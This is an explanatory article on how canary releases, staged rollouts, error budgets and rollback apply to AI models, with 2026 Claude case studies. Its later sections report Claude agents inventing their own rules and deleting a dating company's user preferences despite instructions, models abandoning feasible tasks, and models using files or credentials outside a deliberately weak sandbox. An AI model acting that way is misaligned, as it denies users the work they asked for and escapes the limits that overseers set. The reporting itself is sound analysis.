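# Canary Releases, Staged Rollouts and Rollback Applied to AI Models

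## How software teams release a change and take it back

Release engineering is the set of processes and tools that take a change from its developers to a running service. Some changes contain faults that testing misses, so software teams give a new version to a small part of their users first, compare it with the old one, extend it to more users in steps, and go back to the old version if something breaks. Engineers developed these practices for ordinary programs such as search engines, maps, phone apps and payment systems. Companies that run large language models (the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude) also release new versions to millions of people and can use the same tools, though how much the tools help depends on how they work.

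Much of the published detail comes from Google's handbooks on site reliability engineering, the company's name for the job of keeping large services running. The texts are several years old. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) completely rewrites the original handbook, but the release-engineering reading list on the page for Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* still points to the older chapters and articles.

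Google's interest in the subject has a simple cause. According to Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's Site Reliability Workbook, pushes of new programs or new settings trigger a majority of its incidents. A team could avoid those incidents by never changing anything, and its customers would sooner or later leave. The same chapter lists five principles for changing things with less risk:

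- Reproducible builds. A build turns source code into a program that can run, and the same source code should give the same program today as it gave last week.
- Automated builds. Once a developer submits code, a machine builds it and stores the result.
- Automated tests. A test suite then checks that the result works.
- Automated deployments. Computers install the program on the servers, with nobody doing it by hand.
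- Small deployments. Each release contains small, self-contained changes.

Reproducible builds let a team restore last week's version. Small deployments make this less disruptive, because few other changes are undone along with the faulty one. The reliability engineer Visser recalls returning a large site to its last good version, the first time anyone had done so in the site's decade of existence. The release he undid contained work by many engineers, who were furious with him because they had to wait a week for their changes to go live.

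### Canaries, stages, flags and rollbacks

Suppose a web service sends product prices to shoppers' browsers. Its developers have written a new version with a fault that their tests missed, which makes 20% of requests fail. If they install it everywhere at once, every shopper will face that failure rate until somebody repairs the fault.

A canary release limits how many users a faulty change can affect. The team sends a small portion of the traffic, say 5%, to servers running the new version (the canary) and leaves the rest on the old version (the control). Google defines canarying as putting a change into part of a service for a limited time and evaluating how it does there. The name comes from the birds that miners carried underground, which succumbed to gas before the miners did. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, describes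 a case where Google skipped this step. Engineers were fairly sure that a change to YouTube's caching settings was harmless, so they pushed it worldwide at once, and it disrupted the service for 13 minutes.

If the canary looks healthy, the team begins a staged rollout, raising the share of users or traffic on the new version step by step. According to Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, the new version usually goes to a few machines in one datacenter, then to all the machines in that datacenter, then to every machine worldwide, and the team observes it after each step. The pace depends on how much is at stake. According to Google's *Release Engineering*, the rollout of a large public-facing service starts in one cluster of machines and expands exponentially, while a rollout to sensitive infrastructure may take several days and move between geographic regions.

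A feature flag is a switch that turns a behaviour on or off for chosen users without a new deployment. Suppose a team adds discounts to the price service. It installs the code with the flag off, then turns it on for 1% of shoppers, then 10%, and eventually 100%. If the discounts are wrong, the team turns off that feature and leaves everything else in place. Flags matter most for programs on other people's devices. Google can fix its web mail within hours by sending new code to browsers, but it cannot do that with a phone app, so the app's developers ship new functions switched off and turn them on from the server.

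When a fault gets through, the team can roll back, which means returning the service to an earlier version, or roll forward, which means leaving the new version running and repairing it with another change. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, advises against rolling forward even when the bug looks small, mainly because developers write the repair under pressure, with a manager standing at their desk and another thousand users hitting the error every minute. Fixes written this way often fail, make things worse or uncover another latent bug, and each one takes the service further from a state that anybody has tested. Hilton sums up Google's rule as "rollbacks are normal". The team that made the release rolls back first and investigates afterwards, and nobody treats a request to roll back as an attack on whoever wrote the code.

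This only works if rolling back is easy and carries little risk. Hilton advises teams that have not rolled back for a few weeks to do so when nothing is wrong, to check that it still works. Walcer and colleagues reached similar advice after a 2016 YouTube outage, in which engineers tried to relieve the servers with a risky load-shedding procedure and set off a cascade of further failures. They also recommend that every service have a "Big Red Button", a simple action that undoes whatever caused the trouble. In one example, an engineer unplugged their desktop computer before a bad change could spread from it.

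### The error budget

The faulty version of the price service fails 20% of requests and receives 5% of traffic, so the service as a whole fails 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% of requests, compared with 20% under a full release. The number of failed requests falls in proportion to the share of traffic sent to the new version.

Whether 1% is acceptable depends on what the team has promised. Google has each team set a service level objective, which is a target for measures such as the share of requests that must succeed. The error budget is 100% minus that target. Google's *Implementing SLOs* gives the example of a service with a 99.9% target and 3 million requests in four weeks. The budget is 0.1% of those requests, or 3,000 errors, so a single outage that causes 1,500 errors uses up half of it.

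At an even load, that service receives about 74 requests a minute. If the faulty release went to all users, it would produce about 15 errors a minute and use up the four-week error budget in under three and a half hours. On a 5% canary, it would produce less than one error a minute, and the budget would last about 67 hours. If engineers needed half an hour to notice the fault and roll back, the full release would cause about 450 errors, or 15% of the budget, while the canary would cause about 22, or less than 1%. Real traffic is never this even, and Google calls its own version of the model flawed but a solid place to start.

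The budget also settles arguments between developers, who want to ship, and reliability engineers, who want nothing to break. Google's *Embracing Risk* describes a scheme in which new releases may go out as long as some budget remains for the quarter. Once failures use it up, releases stop for a time and the effort goes into testing and repair, so developers tend to ask for more caution themselves when the budget runs low. The scheme works only if the reliability team has the authority to stop a launch.

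### Judging a canary

A canary's small size makes it safe but also makes its faults hard to see. The error rate for the whole price service is 1%, which may look like an ordinary bad hour. Engineers have to split the error rate by version to see that one request in five is failing on the canary and almost none on the control.

They also have to choose what to measure. Google recommends ranking the candidate metrics by how well they indicate a problem that users would notice, and keeping the top few, perhaps a dozen at most. For the price service, the best candidates are the error codes that the server returns and its response time. Processor load is a poor candidate because it can rise without harming users, and operators learn to ignore a canary that keeps raising false alarms. Error codes can be ambiguous too. A "not found" code can mean that the server has wrongly stopped serving a page,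 or that someone has posted a broken link on a popular forum. Google's solution is to leave that family of codes out of the comparison and test from outside whether a particular address still works.

A metric must also move only because of the change, so teams compare the canary with a control that runs at the same time. Both then run on the same weekday, with the same news and the same network trouble. Google calls it risky to replace the old version completely and compare this week with last week, because time is one of the biggest sources of change in any metric. After a Monday release, for example, that comparison sets a business day against a weekend, when people use the service differently. Servers that have run for days also have warm caches (stores of recent answers that speed up the next ones), while freshly started canary servers do not. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring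 canary*, a guide for users of an open-source deployment tool, therefore recommends starting a second small group alongside the canary, on the old version and with the same size and traffic, and comparing the two new groups.

The canary and control groups are never perfectly separated. One shopper's browser may send a request to the canary and then another to the control, and the response to the first may change the second. A bad canary can also overload a database that both groups share, so both get worse and the comparison shows no difference. Google therefore wants teams to check absolute targets as well as the difference between the groups.

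The length of a canary is a compromise between releasing quickly and collecting enough data. Spinnaker recommends at least 50 data points per metric and suggests three hours as a starting value. That is too long for a team that releases 20 times a day, but a team that releases once a week can run a canary for much longer. Some faults appear only under heavy load, so a canary run when traffic is low gives little evidence about them. Google runs the canary in stages, starting with a very small one that checks only for crashes and failed requests, followed by a larger one for metrics that need more traffic to be reliable.

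*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes an internal Google system that automatically evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day. The tool that installs a change sets up the canary and sends the service a description of the canary, the control and the period to compare. The service then runs a set of checks, each of which uses a statistical test to compare one metric over time in the canary and the control. If any check fails, the whole release fails. The service returns only PASS or FAIL, and the installing tool continues the release, rolls it back or alerts a person. The developers deliberately left out a confidence score because each installing tool would have had to decide for itself what to do with it. An evaluation needs at least five minutes of data.

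The service tests whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control, and it partly learns what counts as worse from how each check turned out in past releases of the same program. If a check usually failed in those releases, the service treats a new failure as normal and leaves it out of the verdict. This spares engineers much tuning, but a team that keeps retrying a dangerous release can teach the service to accept it. The service also flags some good releases, such as a new version that takes twice as long per request but does a significantly better job. Engineers have sometimes ignored a correct FAIL and pushed a broken release.

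Davidovič and Beyer think the service has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, and they report noticeably more post-incident reviews in groups that do not use it. Those groups may differ in other ways. The team considered measuring the service's effect by ignoring some of its verdicts at random, but dropped the idea because too many other things affect how bad an outage gets.

### What an update to a language model is

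A language model consists of weights, which are a very large set of learned numbers, and a program that uses them to continue a text. Developers first train a base model on a large amount of writing, then shape how it responds in a phase called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights towards a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models, and reinforcement learning then adjusts them towards responses that score well on a variety of reward signals. Each new set of weights is a new model version. OpenAI often tests many minor adjustments to the training separately and then combines them into one updated model. Unlike a small, self-contained release, this update contains many adjustments that all affect the same weights, so the company cannot simply remove one of them.

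A company can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, most easily by editing the system prompt (the standing instructions that the operator places before each conversation), or by changing the software around the model. The output is random by design. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs even when nobody has changed anything, which engineers call nondeterminism. The infrastructure that runs a model can also affect its output. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, serves its models on three makes of chip, and the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes incidents in which it failed to keep changes to that infrastructure from affecting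 what the models produced.

### When rollback works well for code

Rollback works well for ordinary code when engineers can restore the old version exactly, faults quickly show up in a signal that someone can measure, and little of the damage outlasts the faulty version.

Exact restoration is the condition that release engineers have worked on hardest. Google's build tools ignore whatever is installed on the build machine and use fixed versions of everything they need. Each finished package carries a unique hash, a kind of fingerprint, so a team can roll back by installing the exact package that ran before. The weak point is stored data. The first takeaway of The Pragmatic Engineer's *CI/CD with Robert Erez* (2026), a podcast episode on deployment, is "Roll forward, never backwards", because a rollback can leave old code working with a database whose layout has changed. Hilton sees the same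 danger and has a way to avoid it. The team first releases a version whose only change is that it can handle both layouts, then changes the database, and only then releases the new feature, so that the previous version still works at every point. This method needs planning before the data changes, so a team that skipped the planning may only be able to roll forward.

The more common a fault is, the sooner a team can detect it. When a fifth of requests fail, five minutes of data are plenty. Hilton describes a harder case, in which a fault affects only users with an apostrophe in their name and may not show in the overall figures until most of the servers run the new version.

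The need for a measurable signal is easy to overlook because crashes and error codes provide one automatically. A price service that promptly returns the wrong price with a success code passes the two checks best suited to it, response time and error rate. Google checks for this sort of fault by sending inputs with known answers and counting how many come out right, which is possible because a price has a right answer. Even for code, Davidovič and Beyer were surprised by how scarce good health metrics were.

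An error budget is not a good guide when a release does damage that remains after rollback. Google notes that its canary model covers only availability, not incidents such as data leaks. Elsewhere it gives the example of an address-book application. Rolling back fixes a release in which profile pictures fail to load, but if the application shows one user's private contacts to another, Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down while engineers investigate and clean up, because users' loss of trust lasts longer than the bug. Lasting damage can also be more mundane. In February 2017 a fault in Google's login system signed millions of people out of their accounts and caused 32,000 home routers to reset to factory settings. Claims for manual account recovery rose tenfold, and Google needed about 12 hours to recover fully.

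## What exactly is reverted when the product is a model

Engineers roll back the price service by installing one earlier package, which holds almost everything that could have changed. An assistant such as Claude has no single package, because its answers depend on the weights, the system prompt, the harness (the software around the model that manages its context, tools and settings), the default amount of reasoning, the code that runs the model on servers, the safety filters, and any notes the product keeps about the user. Different teams can change these layers on different days. When users correctly notice that answers have got worse, they may blame the model for a change in another layer.

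Some layers are also easier to revert than others. The times below are rough estimates based on how each layer reaches the user.

| Layer | What marks a version | Time to go back | Can a feature flag control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A model name and snapshot date | Minutes if servers still run the old model, longer if engineers must load it again | Only as a whole: a flag can choose between two models |
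| System prompt | The text itself, which a team can store like code | Minutes if a server adds it, a new release if the app contains it | Yes, line by line |
| Harness | A release number | As long as users take to update, if it runs on their machines | Yes, feature by feature |
| Reasoning effort | One default value per model | Minutes | Yes, it is already a setting |
| Serving code | A release number | Hours, machine by machine | Yes, in parts |
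| Safety filters | Their own settings, apart from the weights | Minutes to hours | Yes, by topic or customer |
| User memory | Nothing, since it changes with every conversation | A restore from backup, if one exists | A flag can stop the product reading it |

Providers replace weights less often than any other part of the product and label them most clearly. Reverting to earlier weights means sending requests to the old model again, and a company can decide this for each request. Anthropic does so with Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its tests and risks, describes filters that look for requests on subjects such as hacking. When a filter triggers in the Claude apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the app tells the user.

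Anthropic offers the same weights under two names, Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for vetted organisations, and lifts some of the filters for Mythos. This works like a feature flag set differently for chosen customers, and it affects test scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In about a fifth of Fable's attempts, a filter triggered and Opus 4.8 took over. Anthropic has kept adjusting the filters since. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1 did.

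A company can often compensate for a fault in a model's weights by changing the system prompt. Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and Anthropic largely dealt with this by editing the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat website, while it works on the training of later models. The edit helps people who use claude.ai, but a company that builds its own product on the same weights, with its own prompt, has to deal with the fault itself.

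The harness can even determine which model's weights are used. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, hands some subtasks to a cheaper model called Haiku, and users complained that only the detailed log shows this, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. Serving code, the source of Anthropic's 2025 incidents, is ordinary software that engineers can roll back.

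User memory is the layer least like software. The product writes notes about a person during conversations and adds them to later ones. If a faulty version wrote some of those notes, the restored version will still read them, much as old code may run against a database that newer code has changed.

### Why one training change cannot come out again

A programmer who changes a program records the change as a commit, a list of the lines added and removed. Reverting the commit puts the old lines back and leaves every other commit in place, unless a later one touched the same lines. Training leaves no such list. At each step the training software shows the model some examples, calculates how each weight should move to improve the output, and moves a very large number of weights a little:

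new weights = old weights + step(old weights, examples)

The size and direction of each training step depend on the current weights, and therefore on all the steps before it. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0. Training change A moves the weight halfway towards 10, to 5, and change B then moves it halfway towards 4, to 4.5. If the developers try to undo A by subtracting the 5 it added, they get −0.5, whereas training with B alone would have given 2. They now have an untested model that neither A followed by B nor B alone would have produced. They also cannot look up which weights "contain" A, because large models have billions of weights and a single weight can affect many behaviours.

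To remove one stage of a model's training properly, developers have to return to a snapshot from before that stage and repeat the later training without it. That takes time and computing power, and it produces a new version that they must test from the beginning. In an emergency, they can only replace the whole model with an earlier one, and users lose everything the newer model did better.

Developers can make some changes easier to revert by keeping them outside the main weights. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning can train a small set of extra weights and leave the original ones unchanged, so removing the extra weights restores the original model. A steering vector is a set of numbers that software adds to the model's intermediate results as it runs, to influence its output. Software can switch either of these on or off for chosen requests, which makes them the closest thing to a feature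 flag inside a model.

### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

For about six weeks in March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of them to the model weights. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API.

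The first change was to the effort setting, which governs how much reasoning Claude writes out before it answers. More reasoning generally gives better answers, but it is slower and uses up a customer's allowance faster. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 occasionally reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much shorter waits on most tasks, so on March 4 the company made medium the default and explained why in a message inside the product. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and an effort selector, but most users kept the default. On April 7 Anthropic reversed the decision.

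The second change was meant to save money for people who returned to an old session. Anthropic caches a processed copy of a recent conversation so that the next request costs less. It deletes the copy after a period of inactivity, and the next request must then process everything again. For sessions idle for over an hour, Anthropic decided to shrink that request by deleting the old reasoning once. After that first deletion, a bug in the version released on March 26 caused the software to delete all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn. Claude kept editing files with less and less record of why it was making the edits, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and pick odd tools. The constant deletions also meant that requests no longer matched the cached copy, which Anthropic believes is why some users' allowances ran out faster than expected. It fixed the bug on April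 10.

The third change was a sentence in the system prompt. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7, released on April 16, tended to write at length. It instructed the model to use at most 25 words between tool calls (the points at which it runs a command or opens a file) and at most 100 words in its final response, unless the task needed more detail. Internal testing over several weeks had found no harm. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, deleting lines of the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

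The dates of the three faults explain much of the confusion. Only the lower effort was in force from March 4 to March 26. The caching bug overlapped with it for the next 12 days, then continued alone for three more. All three faults were absent from April 10 to April 16, when the length limit arrived. A programmer who had set the effort to high and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until April 16, while a colleague who often left sessions idle might have had two bad weeks from late March. Together, users' reports looked like a broad and inconsistent decline, and at first Anthropic could not tell them from the usual variation in user feedback.

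Reviews and tests failed for a different reason in each case. Anthropic measured the loss of quality from the effort default but misjudged how much users would mind. The caching bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only in stale sessions, which testers had little reason to create. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change to how the product displays reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. With feature flags and internal experiments, employees may test a version of the product that no customer has. Once engineers started looking, they needed more than a week to find the cause. The evaluations that Anthropic ran before releasing the length limit were too narrow to show a 3% drop.

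InfoQ describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from reading code first towards editing it first, with less reasoning. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her claims, but the symptoms closely match the three causes it gives. The company says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made it possible to find the faults.

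Anthropic says that more of its staff will now use the exact public version of Claude Code. It will run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the system prompt, continue to test the effect of single lines, and restrict instructions written for one model to that model. Any change that might trade away intelligence will get a soak period (a fixed time in limited use before wider release), more evaluations and a gradual rollout. Anthropic is also improving its automated code reviewer. When engineers gave Opus 4.7 the faulty code and the code it depended on, it found the caching bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

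These are mostly the practices release engineers already use for ordinary code, applied to a line in a prompt and a default setting. Anthropic rolled back quickly once it knew what was wrong. It reversed the effort default and the prompt line, and rolled forward only on the caching bug. It spent most of the six weeks finding out which layer had changed.

Customers had even less information. A developer can request a model snapshot by name, but Claude Code's users do not choose the system prompt that comes with it. InfoQ quotes a commenter who asked Anthropic to at least announce prompt changes, and mentions a Reddit user who reported that the length instructions were still there after Anthropic had announced their removal.

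### Layers have to fit each other

Anthropic tunes the harness before each model release because each model behaves slightly differently. It wrote the length limit to make Opus 4.7 less wordy, but the limit also reached people using Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which did not have that problem. The only evaluation to show a drop showed the same 3% on both Opus models, so this was a bad instruction for both rather than a clean case of a mismatch between harness and model.

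Anthropic's advice to customers is further evidence of mismatches. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that, at the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic warned that prompts written for earlier models were often too prescriptive for the new one, and suggested removing old instructions where the model did better without them. Detailed steps that helped a weaker model can make a stronger one perform worse. Effort settings also go out of date. Users of Opus 4.6 rejected medium effort as the default in April, but by November Anthropic was recommending it for most tasks with the newer Opus 5.5, according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

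This makes a partial rollback risky. If Anthropic had found a serious fault in Opus 4.7 on April 18 and sent everyone back to Opus 4.6, users would have received the old weights with a length limit written for the new ones, which is not what they had on April 15. A company that returned from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.6 today and left the effort setting at medium would recreate the combination that people complained about in March.

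Six of the seven layers (all except user memory) can go back to an earlier version, so with one old and one new version of each there are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations. A team that has tested only the complete old set and the complete new set has tested two of them. It is safest to record which versions ran together and restore all of them at once. The drawback, which Visser's colleagues complained about, is that this also undoes good changes released in the same period. Restoring everything works best when a company changes one layer at a time and leaves a gap before the next change. On April 16, Anthropic instead released Opus 4.7 and the length limit together.

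### Switches that users cannot see

Hidden feature flags rarely bother anyone in ordinary software. If a shop shows a new discount to 1% of shoppers, the other 99% still see correct prices. Fable 5, however, launched on June 9, 2026 with a hidden switch that deliberately made the product worse.

The restriction applied to requests about building the most advanced language models, including requests about systems that train them across many computers and about the design of machine learning chips. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might not take similar precautions. Fable openly handed requests about hacking or biology to an older model, but it kept answering the model-building requests itself, with its effectiveness reduced and no notice to the user. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, preserved the original paragraph of the system card, which lists prompt modification,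 steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as possible methods. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, notes that the card was 319 pages long and that Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Anthropic had disclosed that the switch existed, but users could not find out whether it was on for them. A model's answers vary from run to run, so a weakened answer looks much like an ordinary bad one. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models for his work in such an underhand way. Within two days Anthropic apologised and announced that it would visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and give a reason for the refusal on the API.

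Willison also reproduces Anthropic's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so making it robust enough takes time. Anthropic could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. The company now calls this the wrong tradeoff. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives with the replacement while Anthropic refined the filters. Willison would have preferred the company to drop the restriction entirely.

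The withdrawal went well in release-engineering terms. Anthropic could remove the hidden switch in days because the switch worked outside the main weights, through what the system card calls "runtime modification" of the model's capabilities. Such switches can still have side effects. Anthropic says that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, that it tracked this problem, and that the launched version did not increase the model's apparent distress.

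By November Anthropic had moved some restrictions into the model itself. When it released Fable 5.2 on November 9, it said it had changed the training to limit certain abilities that could directly speed up the creation of new AI systems. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, points out that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had received an earlier version that was stronger at AI research than the released one. Anthropic cannot switch this limit off for a trusted customer the way it lifts a filter for Mythos users, so a customer who objects to it has to use a different model.

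### The complaints of November 2026

Over Thanksgiving weekend, users accused Claude of sabotaging their work. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) collects the loudest accusations. The pixel artist Astropulse posted images from two image generators he had trained. The generator Claude helped build still drew broken figures after 24,000 training steps, while the one built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon drew clean figures after 4,000. Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking company Keeper, said Claude had secretly added rules to ignore his members' skin-tone preferences.

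According to a timeline Kozloski published, Keeper's machine-learning lead asked on October 20 for every preference to stay unless it hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. Within two hours, helper agents (copies of the model that work on parts of a task) had labelled ethnicity a protected trait and set aside both ethnicity and skin tone. On October 22 Claude assured an engineer that the skin-tone preferences would stay, and hours later an agent deleted them. On November 20 a different agent, on a new task, picked up the rule that skin tone was protected. By Keeper's count, about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely.

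According to РБК-Україна's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch, Anthropic spokesman Edwin Arbus denied any sabotage. He said the company had not trained Claude to disrupt users' work and, apart from the first two days of Fable 5, does not degrade answers about AI research while serving them. He attributed part of the behaviour to "overcaution", in which Claude writes rules for itself during a long task and then follows them so strictly that it refuses to do things it is allowed to do. Anthropic has seen this in its own work and in models without the latest training changes, including Opus 5.5.

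Keeper's timeline fits overcaution better than sabotage. Its code history credits Opus 5.5, and the trouble began in October, before Fable 5.2 came out. Anthropic also has no obvious commercial reason to interfere with dating preferences. The strongest words in the accusation, such as "intentionally sabotaged", come from an audit by Gemini Neon, which Kozloski had asked to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code. Questioning Claude would be no better, because a model almost always apologises after a failed session, even if its decision was right, according to Cmpnd founder Drew Breunig, whom the Ukrainian report cites. But overcaution is Anthropic's own diagnosis, and outsiders cannot check it against the company's weights and serving logs. The distinction may matter little to a customer who lost data.

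The hidden switch in June made this harder to sort out. On November 27, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* reported the withdrawn controls as if they were still in force, and Arbus said some critics had relied on the outdated system card. Anthropic had corrected that card on June 11 and noted the change at the front. A company that has once secretly weakened answers will have trouble persuading people that a later fault is unintentional.

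Anthropic is responding to the November fault by rolling forward. Going back to Opus 5.5 would not help, because it has the same fault. A fix will come in future versions, though there is no date yet, according to the Argentine news site Infobae. In the meantime, Anthropic advises users to ask Claude to review the rules it has made for itself and drop those that no longer help with the task.

In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 left feasible programming work unfinished in 6–13% of sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1, according to *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. On open-ended research tasks of medium difficulty, it stopped without running an experiment in 63% of sessions. Returning to version 5.1 might reduce the unfinished programming work, but it would also bring back that version's other habits. Help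 Net Security reports a test in which Anthropic put the models in a deliberately weak sandbox (an enclosure meant to isolate a program from the rest of the computer) and gave them tasks that they could mostly solve only by getting out. Mythos 5.1 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 21% of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Nobody can combine the better sandbox behavior of one set of weights with the diligence of the other, so changing the instructions and the harness is the quickest remedy available. Anthropic's follow-up tests found that such changes can reduce the number of early stops.

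## Random output and the canary comparison

A working price service returns the same price every time, so a failing canary is easy to spot. A language model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, and there are always a few bad ones. A team running a canary of a model has to find out whether bad answers have become more frequent, which takes far more traffic than noticing a burst of error codes.

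### Where the variation comes from

Most of the variation is deliberate, because the software draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), so the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

Even at temperature 0, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. In a test described in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one came up only 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the answers diverged further from there.

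The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they are added can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In a language model, these errors are tiny and matter only when two candidate tokens are almost tied. An error can then change which token the model picks, and the rest of the output builds on that choice.

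Researchers disagree about why the order of additions changes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* that a graphics chip does many additions in parallel, and their order can depend on how the chip schedules them. Thinking Machines considers this explanation incomplete, because the same multiplication repeated 1,000 times on one chip gives exactly the same result. It blames batching, in which a server processes several people's requests together. The chip splits up its sums differently depending on how many requests there are, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. When the company rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer affected the order, all 1,000 answers it generated were identical.

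Hardware and number formats have similar effects. Yuan and colleagues ran the same models at temperature 0 in 12 configurations, combining two types of chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, one reasoning model's score on a small set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 configurations. In 32-bit arithmetic, the score was the same in every configuration. On a set of 500 maths problems, the standard deviation in bf16 was only about 1 point, so much of the larger variation probably comes from the small number of questions in the first set.

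*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared two 16-bit formats on identical hardware and found different text for 49–100% of prompts, depending on the model and the test. Different text is often just as good. On one set of programming problems, a small Qwen model produced the same text in both formats only 26% of the time, but the two programs both passed or both failed 97.6% of the time. The study tested only small models, with at most about 12 billion weights.

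Customers cannot request greedy decoding from some of the newest commercial models. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and the OpenAI models it tested, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected the temperature setting. Google's Gemini models accepted the setting but ignored it.

Providers could remove the rounding differences, but their models would run more slowly. In Thinking Machines' test, one chip normally produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds. The repeatable version took 55 seconds at first and 42 after some improvement. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that a server produced 931 tokens a second for 11 requests. When one of them needed repeatable output, the usual method slowed the whole batch to 415. The paper's own system writes at full speed, then recomputes the text in fixed-size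 pieces and discards any tokens that do not match, so it mainly slows the requests that need repeatable output.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against fully deterministic models. This dispute matters less for a canary than it seems, because even a perfectly repeatable model can answer differently when a user adds a comma, and new weights produce new text for almost every prompt. Repeatability is most useful when engineers change something that should not affect the text, such as the serving code.

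### Why one bad answer proves little

Suppose the old version of an assistant fails on 1.0% of requests and the new version on 1.2%. If a user reports a bad answer from the new version, the report is only weak evidence that the new version is worse, because a bad answer is only 1.2 times as likely from the new version as from the old one. Sending the same prompt to the old version once doesn't show which version is worse either, because the result is one more random draw.

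Du and colleagues found that on one set of school maths problems, 19% of a small model's final answers switched between right and wrong when only the number format changed. They note that two such runs can disagree on many individual questions and still have similar overall accuracy. To show that a new version does worse on a particular prompt, a tester has to run that prompt many times on each version and compare the failure rates.

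Users form their impressions from far fewer tries than a canary comparison uses. Willison writes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints about declining quality often turn out to be unfounded. Investigating every complaint would waste most of a provider's effort, but a provider that dismissed them would miss the real faults, as Anthropic nearly did in August 2025.

### How many responses a comparison needs

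Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, gave drug researchers a rule simple enough to memorise. For failure rates it reads:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of responses needed in each group, p is the average of the two failure rates, and d is the difference between them. The rule holds for a test with 5% significance and 80% power. Such a test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the versions are equally good, and it misses a real difference of size d 20% of the time.

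The 16 follows from those two choices. The measured difference must exceed about 2 standard errors to count as statistically significant, and the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that for this to happen four times out of five. Squaring 2.84 and doubling it, because both groups contribute random error, gives about 16.

For a rise from 1.0% to 1.2%, p is 0.011 and d is 0.002:

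n ≈ 16 × 0.011 × 0.989 / 0.002² ≈ 43,500 responses per group

The difference enters as a square, so detecting a rise half as large takes about four times as many responses.

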